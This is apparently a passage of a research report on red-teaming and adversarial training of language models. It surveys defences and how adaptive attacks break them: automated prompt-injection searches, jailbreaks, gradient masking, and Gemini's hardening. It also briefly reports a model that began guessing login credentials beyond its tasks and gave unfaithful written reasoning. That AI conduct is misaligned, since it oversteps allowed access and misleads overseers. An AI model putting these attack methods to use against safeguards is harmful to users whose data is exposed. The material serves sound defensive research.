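The card describes the attacks in much more detail than the repairs. Anthropic says it tests its models to find and patch jailbreaks, and is working on how its classifiers interact. It keeps one set of 110 browser tests out of training so they remain a fair check. One repair from earlier in the year is better documented. After a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with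 New Security Guardrails*. That figure measures success against the attack that prompted the repair, like the 11:40 alert in the bank example.

| | OpenAI, Atlas (2025) | Microsoft, Phi-3 (2024) | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A language model trained for the purpose, and human testers | A separate in-house team with automated tools | An in-house program, contractors, Gray Swan, crowd workers |
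| What the attacker sees | The agent's actions and private reasoning | The replies of release candidates | For the in-house program, replies and notices of blocked requests |
| How fast a fix ships | No time given | In a later training round, before release | No time given |
| What changes | The model, monitoring, standing instructions | The model | Classifiers and training environments |
| Who judges success | Not named | Software, with corrections by the red team | Programs that check the outcome, and Anthropic's own review |

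OpenAI presents its loop as a rapid response, but outsiders can't tell how rapid it is without knowing when OpenAI found an attack and when it released the fix. The missing information about the judge also matters, because the judge's mistakes would shape what the attacker learns to look for.

### Where the purple-team comparison holds

In the Atlas loop, each side learns in detail what the other did, which is also the most useful feature of the bank's exercise. The attacker sees why a draft attack failed, and OpenAI sees every step of a successful one. Microsoft's arrangement was closer to a series of ordinary red-team tests with a report after each, except that the next test came as soon as a new candidate was ready. Anthropic uses both approaches, with a program that can adjust to each refusal and outside testers who report their findings.

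The comparison is weaker for repairs. A bank that dislikes its new detection rule can delete it, and the other rules will work as before. A laboratory can't remove a round of training as cleanly. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and even the smallest Phi-3 model has 3.8 billion of them. Training against a new attack may change parameters that helped the model resist an old one. If the cinema trains its chatbot to refuse crossword clues about endings, the grandmother story might start to work again. Someone would have to try the story to find out, because nobody could tell from reading the new parameters.

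Anthropic's results from one model to the next are compatible with this worry. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. In long conversations, it handled questions about biological weapons better but requests about surveillance and influence campaigns worse. Much else in training may have changed between the two models, though, so we can't conclude that one repair undid another.

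Repairs outside the model are more like detection rules. A team can add or remove a classifier without retraining the model, and a person can read the standing instructions and delete a line. Such instructions can have a large effect. When Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests, about 5.3% of the responses gave some help without standing instructions, compared with about 0.5% with the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website. Microsoft also relies on defenses outside the model against prompt injection, including spotlighting, which isolates text from untrusted sources, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. But separate parts of a system can still interfere with each other, as they did when Anthropic's classifier passed requests to an older model.

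### Failures without a clear cause

The bank's two teams could trace their missing alert to a workstation with the wrong logging settings. A simulator's record of an attack on Atlas is just as detailed, but it mostly covers what the agent read and did. It can show that the agent mistook an email for an instruction, but not what in the agent's training led to the mistake or which other emails would have the same effect. The agent's written reasoning may offer clues, though it is not always a faithful account of how the model reached its decision. Anthropic tests its models for unfaithful reasoning and found slightly more of it in the model behind Fable 5.1 than in Opus 5.

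Without an underlying cause to fix, developers train the agent on examples. They can show it the resignation email and a few thousand other emails with planted instructions, and reward it for ignoring those instructions. Depending on which other emails they choose, the agent may learn to distrust instructions in all emails or only in those about resigning.

Developers can trace some failures to faults in the training material. During the training of Fable 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some practice tasks on a simulated computer rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that the model had begun guessing them in other tasks too. Anthropic checked every task in that part of the training and removed the faulty ones from future runs.

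Critics of the Atlas loop argue that prompt injection also has a known cause, which the loop doesn't remove. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, who says that red teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". He wants much clearer limits on what these agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. McGraw makes the same complaint about patches that treat symptoms, but nobody yet has a complete cure for prompt injection. OpenAI argues that its loop makes attacks harder and more expensive, which could be true even if Eriksen is right about the cause.

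### When attacker and target are related

OpenAI's attacker and the agent it attacks are both OpenAI models, and they may have learned from much of the same text. If that text contained few scams in Welsh, the attacker might rarely write one, and the agent might have little practice in spotting them. The loop could then run for months without exposing this weakness, even though a Welsh-speaking criminal might find it quickly.

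Microsoft also used the same model for attack and defence in its work on Phi-3. GPT-4 played the attacker in automated conversations, rewrote some of the responses in the training data and scored the results of an automated safety benchmark. If GPT-4 failed to recognise some kind of harm, it could have left it out of its attacks, kept it in the training data and then marked it as safe. The red team partly guarded against this by checking its automated scores by hand, and its human testers ran the gradual escalation themselves.

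OpenAI has reported that its attacker found strategies its human testers had missed. To measure the attacker's blind spots, OpenAI would also need to count the strategies that human testers found and the attacker missed.

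## What does adversarial training optimise, and how does it overfit?

OpenAI is approximately solving an optimisation problem when it retrains its browser agent on the attacks that currently defeat it. The standard statement of that problem comes from work on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "lorry". An attacker can often make a classifier mistake a cat for a lorry by making changes to the picture that are too small for a person to notice.

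### The worst attack in an allowed set

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's aim as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters, which the defender can adjust.
- x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the correct answer for it.
- δ is the change that the attacker makes to x.
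- S is the set of changes the attacker may make. A common choice lets the attacker move each colour value in the photograph by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.
- L is the loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is badly wrong.
- E is the average over all the inputs that the model might meet.

The "max" is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that does the most damage to this model on this photograph. The "min" is the defender's problem of finding parameters that keep that damage low. If the defender could bring the expression close to zero, almost no attack in S would work, whether or not anyone had thought of it. This is a much stronger guarantee than a patch against known attacks provides, but it covers nothing outside S.

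Nobody can compute the maximum loss for a large network, so adversarial training uses the loss from whatever change the attacker finds. That loss is at most the true maximum, so it can make the network look more robust than it is during training. Any guarantee of robustness therefore depends on how well the attacker searches.

For pictures, the search can follow the gradient, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. A one-step attack computes the gradient once and moves every colour value by the full amount allowed in the direction that raises the loss. The attacked picture is x + ε × sign(gradient), where x is the original picture and ε is the limit on the change to each value. A multi-step attack takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls back any value that has changed by more than the limit. It usually finds more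 damaging changes but takes longer.

Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that the multi-step search comes close to the true maximum. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model robust to this attack would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. A classifier they trained this way got only 46% of attacked photographs right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, though that was a record at the time.

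### Ten units of effort

Suppose a defender has 10 units of effort to divide among defending against three attacks, A, B and C. Each attack's success rate starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 for each unit assigned to it, to a minimum of 0. The defender knows about A and B and assigns 5 units to each.

| Invented example | A succeeds | B succeeds | C succeeds | Average on A and B | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
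| 5 units on A, 5 on B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3⅓ units on each | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The even split has the better worst case, so it is the better defence under the min-max objective, even though it looks clearly worse on a test of only A and B. The average success rate over all three attacks is 0.33 for both defences, so an attacker who picked at random would do equally well against either. But real attackers don't pick at random for long, and once somebody discovers C and posts it on a forum, the success rate against the first defence rises to 1.

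This defender can't choose the even split because they don't know C exists. A better search could help by finding C in time to put some effort into defending against it. So could generalisation, where work on A and B also weakens C. If each unit of effort spent on A or B also lowered C's success rate by 0.05, the first defence would leave C at 0.5, even if the defender never discovered it.

### When the training attack is too weak

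Researchers found several ways that adversarial training of image classifiers can fail while the training figures look good. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 against the one-step attack, which needs little computation, and then tested them against a 50-step attack with ten restarts. In the simplest version, each training attack started from the unaltered photograph, and the classifier got 85% of ordinary photographs right and 0% of the attacked ones.

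They named this catastrophic overfitting. It is overfitting to an attack, because a stronger attack makes the classifier fail even on the photographs it trained on. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) records it in one training run. Around the 13th pass through the photographs, accuracy against a ten-step attack fell suddenly, while accuracy against the one-step attack jumped, even on new photographs. A developer who tested on new photographs with only the one-step attack would have seen an improvement just as the defence collapsed.

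Wong and colleagues think a lack of variety partly caused the problem. A one-step attack from the unaltered photograph moves each colour value by the full limit or not at all, so the classifier is never trained on the changes in between. When they ran a multi-step attack on a collapsed classifier, it tended to succeed with those intermediate changes. Starting each training attack from a random point within the limit raised accuracy on attacked photographs from 0% to 44%. Training against a multi-step attack reached 51%, but took 69 minutes instead of 12. Most of the gain therefore came from adding variety to a weak attack rather than from using a stronger one.

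Even with the random start, a larger step pushed the altered values back to the edge of the allowed range, and accuracy fell to 0% again. The collapse is easy to detect with a five-step attack on one small batch of training photographs. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain one-step training as a baseline for methods meant to overcome it.

### When training goes on too long

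Training against a strong attack doesn't prevent overfitting either. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against a ten-step attack and tested it with the same kind of attack on new photographs. Its error rate on the attacked new photographs rose from 43.2% just after the 100th of 200 passes through the training data to 51.4% by the end, even though its error rate on the attacked training photographs kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. They also continued training a classifier that others had released for ImageNet, a much larger collection, and its error rate under attack rose from 62.7% at its best to an average of 85.5%, though it fluctuated considerably.

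This surprised people because large networks usually keep improving, or at least don't get worse, when trained for longer. The CIFAR-10 classifier improved slightly on ordinary photographs during the same period, so testing it without attacks would not have shown that it was getting worse at resisting them.

Rice and colleagues cured this by setting aside 1,000 training photographs, attacking them at intervals during training, and keeping the version of the classifier that did best on them. On a smaller network, the version they kept had an error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best version at any point. They also found that stopping early brought the plain method level with nearly all the newer training algorithms that claimed to beat it, so some of the apparent progress in defences had come from choosing a good moment to stop. For example, one rival had reported an error of 43.4%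 on the same test where the plain method, stopped early, had 43.2%.

For the cinema chatbot, robust overfitting would mean that it had memorised 80 grandmother stories but still failed on new ones. Testing it on 20 held-out grandmother stories would reveal this, but catastrophic overfitting shows up only when the tester changes the attack.

### When the model hinders the attacker

The loss in adversarial training can fall because the model has become harder to attack, or because the attacker has become worse at attacking it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training against one-step attacks can produce the second outcome. The classifier's loss becomes sharply curved close to each photograph, so the gradient there no longer points towards the damaging changes. Researchers call this gradient masking. These changes still exist, and an attacker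 who finds them another way can use them.

Their main example was an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin had helped to train against a one-step attack for an earlier paper. That attack caused errors on 69.6% of photographs for an ordinary classifier of the same design but only 26.6% for the trained one, close to its 22% error rate with no attack. Tramèr and colleagues then changed the attack to take a small random step away from the photograph before computing the gradient. The new attack caused errors on 64.8% of photographs for the trained classifier and 80% for the ordinary one. Training therefore reduced errors by about 15 percentage points against the new attack, compared with 43 against the original.

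They also checked whether training had weakened the attack itself. Attacks computed on the trained classifier caused errors on 31% of photographs when tested on a different, undefended classifier, compared with 39% for attacks computed on the ordinary classifier. The trained classifier did well partly because the attacks computed on it were weaker. Similarly, a chatbot could give the same flat refusal to every failed attempt. An attacker who learns from near misses would make no progress, but the grandmother story would still work for anyone who tried it.

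This failure depends on the attacker computing its attacks from the parameters that the defender is adjusting. Tramèr and colleagues therefore added attacks computed on other, fixed classifiers, because the defender couldn't affect the quality of those attacks. When they tested with attacks built on classifiers not used in training, the error rate under the worst of these attacks fell from 40.8% to 34%. Adding one more fixed classifier hardly helped, so they credited the separation of attacker and defender more than the extra variety. The gain was limited to attacks built on other classifiers, and an attacker with full access who began with the random step did about as well as before.

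Designers can also build gradient masking into a defence, for instance by adding a processing step that has no usable gradient or by altering each picture at random. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. When a step had no usable gradient, they ran it as normal but computed the gradient as if it were a smooth step that did nearly the same thing. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

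The multi-step training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. It kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with its original claim. Athalye and colleagues note that such training gives only limited protection when the attacker measures the size of a change differently, so that the attack falls outside S.

A tester can check for gradient masking by comparing attacks. An attack with full access to the model should succeed at least as often as one without it, and an attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as one with a single step. If either is false, the model is probably masking its gradient. The ImageNet classifier failed the first comparison. Attacks computed on an undefended classifier caused errors on about 36% of photographs, while the one-step attack on the defended classifier's own gradient caused errors on 26.6%.

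### What changes with text

An attacker can change a colour value slightly, from 120 to 121, but can only replace a word with a different one. The attacker can use the gradient to choose which word to swap, but then has to test the swap. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this search as extremely inefficient and close to random. They also judged that people still found better attacks than programs did, though OpenAI's Atlas attacker has since found some attacks that human testers missed.

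The allowed set S is harder to define. An attacker who alters a picture of a cat must leave it looking like a cat, because a classifier that answers "dog" to a picture of a dog has made no mistake. This is a reason to limit the size of the change. A jailbreak has no such limit, because the cinema's chatbot should keep the ending secret whatever the customer types, so S includes every possible text. Even then, it can be unclear whether an attack has succeeded. If a customer types out the ending and the chatbot repeats it on request, the chatbot has printed a spoiler but revealed nothing the customer didn't already know.

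The loss is also vague for language models. A program can check whether a classifier labelled an image "cat", but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, which researchers usually leave to another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that after a decade of work, researchers have largely failed to solve even the image problem, where the changes are small and the answers are clear. Nasr and colleagues add that researchers no longer test most language model defences against strong adaptive attacks.

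In practice, developers choose a manageable S, such as paraphrases of a request, or strings of characters that a program optimises and appends to it. This puts them in the position of the defender with 10 units of effort. *MixAT* (2025) reports tests of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 40 harmful requests, with one version trained on optimised strings and another on paraphrases.

| Zephyr-7B, 40 harmful requests | Optimised strings succeed | Paraphrases succeed | At least one of seven methods succeeds |
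|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Trained on optimised strings | 0% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% |

Each version resists the attack it was trained on almost perfectly, but both have the same poor worst case. Training on one attack did give some protection against the other. Training on paraphrases cut the success rate of optimised strings from 85% to 55%, and training on strings cut the success rate of paraphrases by 22.5 points. Different teams trained the two versions, so other differences may have contributed. The test used only 40 requests, so each one changes the success rate by 2.5 points.

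### Attacking the numbers inside the model

One way around the problem of discrete text is to attack the model's internal numbers directly. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called an embedding, which later layers turn into further lists called activations. An attacker with access to the model can change either kind by a small amount in any direction, just like a colour value. Training a model against these attacks is called continuous adversarial training when the attacks change embeddings and latent adversarial training when they change activations.

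The developer supplies a set of harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Training then alternates between two steps.

1. The attacker searches for the nudge δ, within a size limit, that makes the harmful answer most probable.
2. The defender adjusts the parameters to increase log p(refusal) − log p(harmful answer), where p is the probability that the model assigns to each answer with the nudge in place.

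The defender also trains on ordinary questions, because a model that refused everything would do very well on the second step. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical recipe for latent training. In each of 500 rounds, the attacker takes 16 gradient steps to perturb the embeddings and the activations of three deeper layers.

Continuous and latent training are attractive mainly because they cost less than training on optimised strings. *MixAT* estimates that the computing needed to train Zephyr-7B costs about $192 with optimised strings, about $20 with continuous training and about $8 with latent training. A laboratory can easily afford any of these for a model this small, but *MixAT* finds that costs rise roughly in line with model size.

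It isn't obvious why this should help against text, since a nudged embedding usually corresponds to no actual word. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a partial explanation. They studied a much simplified model that learns straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt, and proved an upper limit on the error that an attacker can cause by altering the last few examples. This limit falls as the nudges allowed during training get larger. A falling limit doesn't prove that the error itself falls, and a chatbot is very different from this simplified model. Still, the theory yielded a useful prediction, that training would work better if the table of embeddings stretched its inputs by similar amounts in all directions. When Fu and Wang added a term to encourage this, six real language models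 achieved a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

Adversarial training can also generalise within one kind of attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier theoretical and experimental work in which training on short appended strings protected models against much longer ones. The length a model could withstand grew with the square of the length used in training. A defender who can search only for short strings may therefore also get protection from long ones.

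Continuous training can protect a model from one kind of attack without protecting it from another. In the *MixAT* tests of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, it cut the success rate of optimised strings from 47.5% to 7.5%. It didn't help against an attacking language model that repeatedly rewrites the request, which succeeded on 67.5% of requests before training and 70% after. This makes sense if the nudges stay close to the original request, because a rewrite can move much further away, for example by turning "How does the film end?" into a bedtime story about a grandmother.

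In *MixAT*, the method of the same name starts from paraphrases and slightly changes their embeddings, so that training also covers inputs close to paraphrases such as the bedtime story. After this training, at least one of the seven attack methods succeeded on 25% of requests, compared with 82.5% after continuous training alone. Adding some optimised strings to the training reduced this to 15% but took nearly eight times as much computation.

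*MixAT* also tests the effect of coupling. Its usual method generates attacks against the current state of the model, while a static version generates them all in advance against the original model. With the static version, the share of requests for which at least one attack method succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B (from 10 requests to 21), and Zephyr-7B also did worse. Keeping the attacks current therefore helped here, whereas Tramèr and colleagues got better results by adding attacks from outside. The strength of the attacker probably explains the difference. A model can easily spoil a one-step attack, while paraphrases don't depend on the gradient. Self-play goes further by letting the attacker learn as well.

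### Natural-sounding prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute the failure of adversarial training to a poor search for the worst-case perturbation around each training prompt and a poor choice of prompts to search around. They argue that earlier methods concentrated on the search and neglected the choice of prompts, which is why a model may resist an elaborate optimised string but comply with a request rephrased in the past tense.

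To get better prompts, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text without having to write from left to right. They gave it the start of a harmful answer and had it fill in requests that might naturally have come before. For each harmful behaviour in their training set, they generated 1,000 such prompts, kept the 16 that worked best on the target model and ran continuous training on those. They then tested Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful behaviours from a different collection.

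| Training of Llama 3 8B | Optimised strings succeed | Random changes, many tries, succeed | Filled-in prompts succeed | At least one of five methods succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Mixed, with optimised strings | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Filled-in prompts, no nudges | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
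| Filled-in prompts and nudges | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The fourth row is the mixed method that had a worst case of 15% in its own tests a year earlier. The requests and the judge are different here, but it still scores between 1% and 4% on the four other attack methods. Almost all of the 77% comes from an attack that the earlier tests didn't include. The "worst case" in such a table is only the worst of the attacks the testers had, just as the "max" in training is only the best attack the search found.

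The bottom rows support the division into two errors. Training on filled-in prompts without nudges left the model open to random changes, and training on nudges without filled-in prompts left it open to filled-in prompts. Raising the number of different prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of filled-in prompts from 54% to 22%, but a single effective prompt per behaviour protected the model better than 16 ineffective ones. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) drops the fixed harmful answer that the attacker usually aims for, so that training covers more kinds of misbehaviour, and reports better robustness with no loss of usefulness.

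The 36% in the last row calls for the same caution as the 15%. Hu and colleagues used the filling-in method to produce prompts for both training and testing, so the largest improvement in the table is against a kind of attack the model was trained on. Their result on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba, is better still at 18%, but has the same limitation. A stronger test would use natural-sounding prompts from people, or from a program not used in training.

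## Do hardened models withstand an attacker who arrives later?

Once a developer releases a hardened model, a new attacker can study the finished defence and keep trying attacks until one works. Researchers have taken this role against published defences for language models, Google's Gemini models and programs that play the board game Go. They usually found an attack that worked, although hardening sometimes made the search longer or the attack less successful.

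### Twelve defences, attacked one at a time

The widest of these tests, published at USENIX Security in 2026, is by Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. The 12 defences they tested work in four ways. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on attacks, some filter the model's inputs or outputs, and some run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

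The researchers had four methods of attack and chose whichever seemed most likely to break a given defence. They used gradients against only one, because gradients are still unreliable for text. Against four defences they used a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. They held a contest for human attackers. Against AI agents, their main automated method was a search:

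1. A language model writes eight candidate texts to plant where the agent will read them, for example in a calendar entry.
2. A program runs the agent on each candidate and records what the agent does.
3. A second language model grades each attempt from 1 to 10 and comments on it.
4. The program stores the most promising attempts, along with some varied ones, and shows a selection to the first model, which writes the next eight.

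Without the grades, the search would be nearly random until its first success. Each search could query the agent up to 800 times, but most stopped improving after 100 or 200 queries.

The agents worked on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks that comes with stock attacks. Two of the defences add instructions to the prompt, one by marking off untrusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after it. Against these defences, the stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and the search more than 95% of the time. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71%.

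MELON, one of the hidden checks, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instructions for them probably came from the planted text. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know it was there, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Knowledge of the defence therefore added 19 points, but most of the attacker's success came from persistence.

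### Defences trained on known attacks

Three of the 12 defences train the model on attacks, so they are the closest to how laboratories harden models. Their designers combined attacks generated from simple rules with attacks optimised by a program, and expected this variety to protect against unseen attacks too.

StruQ, which is meant to stop planted text from changing a model's task, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, but their attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against it 100% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests. The developers of MetaSecAlign, which protects agents, had reported that AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time.

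For MetaSecAlign we also have the control that the cinema example lacked. MetaSecAlign is a public model, Llama 3.3 70B, with extra training, and Nasr and colleagues ran the same search against the model with and without that training. They also combined each version with PIGuard.

| Agent built on Llama 3.3 70B | Stock attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
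|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| PIGuard filter | 1% | 61% | 45 | 31% |
| Both | 0% | 64% | 93 | 38% |

The training reduced the stock attack's success rate by 30 percentage points and the search's by 4, or about three of the 80 test cases. This is close to the second row of the cinema table, where the fix matched the wording. PIGuard did better against the search, but with it the agent completed only about half as many of its ordinary tasks.

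MetaSecAlign was trained on template attacks outside the agent setting, where it had no tools to use, yet it still resisted a template attack when acting as an agent. That resistance hardly carried over at all to attacks that a search had fitted to the model.

These defences failed against familiar kinds of attack in new words. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning mostly beat them by imitating messages from whoever runs the system. The search tried other languages, encodings, formats and disguises, and the researchers noticed no completely new strategy.

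Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attacker can also learn to fool an automated judge. They left out defences that make an agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Such an agent is immune to most of the attacks they tested, but it can do fewer kinds of task. Their results therefore provide little evidence about changes to the design of the whole system.

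### People and programs

More than 500 people competed in the contest for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it dealt with their text, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The shortest successful text for each challenge won an extra prize, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked.

At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search program attempted. The program succeeded on 20 of them (69%). This is good evidence that the other nine had weaknesses the program missed, so a developer who relied on it alone would have wrongly passed them.

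The comparison is weaker evidence that people are better attackers, because it sets one run of the program against up to several hundred people. The researchers think several runs would have done considerably better. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

The contest results are also weak evidence of how hard each defence was to break. On one model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard, and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The two groups of submissions may have come from people with different skills, or people may have reused texts that had worked before.

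### Is the newcomer stronger, or better informed?

The attacks in these tests were stronger than the stock attacks and better tailored to each defence. Strength alone can greatly change a result, as it did when Gray Swan ran a stronger version of Shade against Claude Opus 5.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, come closer to separating the two. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small models, with 100 test cases and full access to the models' parameters. Their program added an optimised string of characters to each planted instruction. One defence paraphrases untrusted text, which should scramble such strings. On the agent built from Llama 3 8B, strings optimised with no defence in place succeeded against the paraphraser 8% of the time, compared with 54% for strings optimised to survive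 paraphrasing. The attacker had the same kind of tool in both cases, so most of the difference probably comes from fitting the attack to the defence.

In most cases, the strings that worked best against a defence were the ones optimised against it. Every defence failed more than half the time against the attack adapted to it, including adversarial training, which had cut the success of ordinary attacks on the other agent from 56% to 12%. But Zhan and colleagues built their training data from attacks that the agent had resisted, discarding those that had succeeded. OpenAI does the opposite with its browser agent, so we can infer little from this result about that kind of loop.

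### How Google hardened Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a test of a large commercial model by the company that was hardening it. Seven people, including Nasr, worked on both this study and the test of 12 defences, so the two are not fully independent.

In their main test, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation. The conversation already contains a private detail, such as the user's passport number, and an attacker has planted text in the email or invitation telling Gemini to pass that detail on. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the right function with the right detail, which a program can check exactly.

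Shi and colleagues calculated the attack success rate differently from Nasr and colleagues, who counted a case as broken if the search found any text that worked in it. Shi and colleagues took the single most successful text and measured how often it worked across 500 conversations the attacker had not seen. A rate of 95% therefore means an attacker could write one invitation, send it to many people and expect it to work on nearly all of those who ask Gemini to summarise it. Writing a highly successful text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

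They then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and tried three automated attacks against each. They first reused texts optimised against the undefended model, then optimised new texts with the defence in place. The table gives the highest rate any of the three attacks reached in the calendar test.

| Defence added to Gemini 2.0 | Texts optimised without the defence | Texts optimised against the defence |
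|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Marks around untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing of untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable strings of words | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Second model compares the response with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
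| Second model compares the response with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapted attacks did at least as well as the unadapted versions in 16 of 24 comparisons, counting the three attacks separately. In the other eight, the researchers suspect something like gradient masking, where the defence gives the attacker's search poor guidance without removing the weakness. A real attacker can use old attack texts as well as new ones, so the higher number in each row is the better estimate of the risk. By that standard, the defence that has a second model read the untrusted text fails 68% of the time. A test with only adapted attacks would have put the failure rate at 15%.

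The last defence held up best, perhaps because the attacker's text never reaches the second model. But in these tests an attack needed only one extra action from Gemini, and Shi and colleagues think the classifiers and the warning probably overfit to that simple setting.

### From attacks to training data

Google also used the attacks to train Gemini 2.5, in three steps.

1. The team created a large and varied set of conversations, with different tools, topics and kinds of private information.
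2. The three attack programs found texts that made Gemini obey the attacker. A fourth program used these as examples and wrote many thousands of new attacks in other styles and for other situations.
3. For each successful attack, the team produced a good response by adding the warning from the table to the prompt. It kept only responses in which Gemini ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked.

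Gemini then trained on the attacks paired with the good responses, and also by reinforcement learning, which doesn't need prepared responses. The fourth program directly addresses the lack of variety in attacks. An ordinary attack run produces only a few successful texts, and a model could learn to recognise those without learning anything about prompt injection.

To check for overfitting, the team kept some tools out of the training data. The training included attacks through email but none through the calendar. The test also used new conversations and private details.

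The researchers replayed 1,799 attack prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were not in the training data. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then reran the attack programs directly against Gemini 2.5.

| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search in ordinary language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
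| Attacking model guided by a critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random words added to an instruction | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%, a much larger improvement than MetaSecAlign achieved, even though the attacks were optimised for the new model. But one text still worked in 94.6% of the calendar conversations. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the adapted attacks.

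The kind of attack seems to matter more than the tool. The calendar's absence from training probably doesn't explain the 94.6%, because the other two attack programs lost more of their effectiveness on the calendar than on email. Gemini 2.5 resisted random words almost completely and ordinary language much less well. The 0% may also slightly overstate its resistance, if something like gradient masking kept the search from finding attacks that work.

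It is hard to say how much the adversarial training contributed, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than 2.0 and the researchers didn't compare it with a version of 2.5 that had skipped this training. They think the greater capability probably made 2.5 easier to attack, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's. If so, the training helped more than the table suggests. On the other hand, the researchers used the same attack programs to generate the training data and to run the test. An attacker with a different method might do better than any of these programs, and Shi and colleagues say they can't quantify the protection against unknown attacks.

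### Why Go is a useful test

With language models, it is hard to tell whether hardening is failing or the task is just too messy. Go is a cleaner test because the rules limit what an attacker can do, every game has a clear winner, and the best programs play far better than any human.

They also have a strange weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In 2022 researchers trained an attacker that lets the program KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs can beat it. A person who knows the trick can easily avoid it by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

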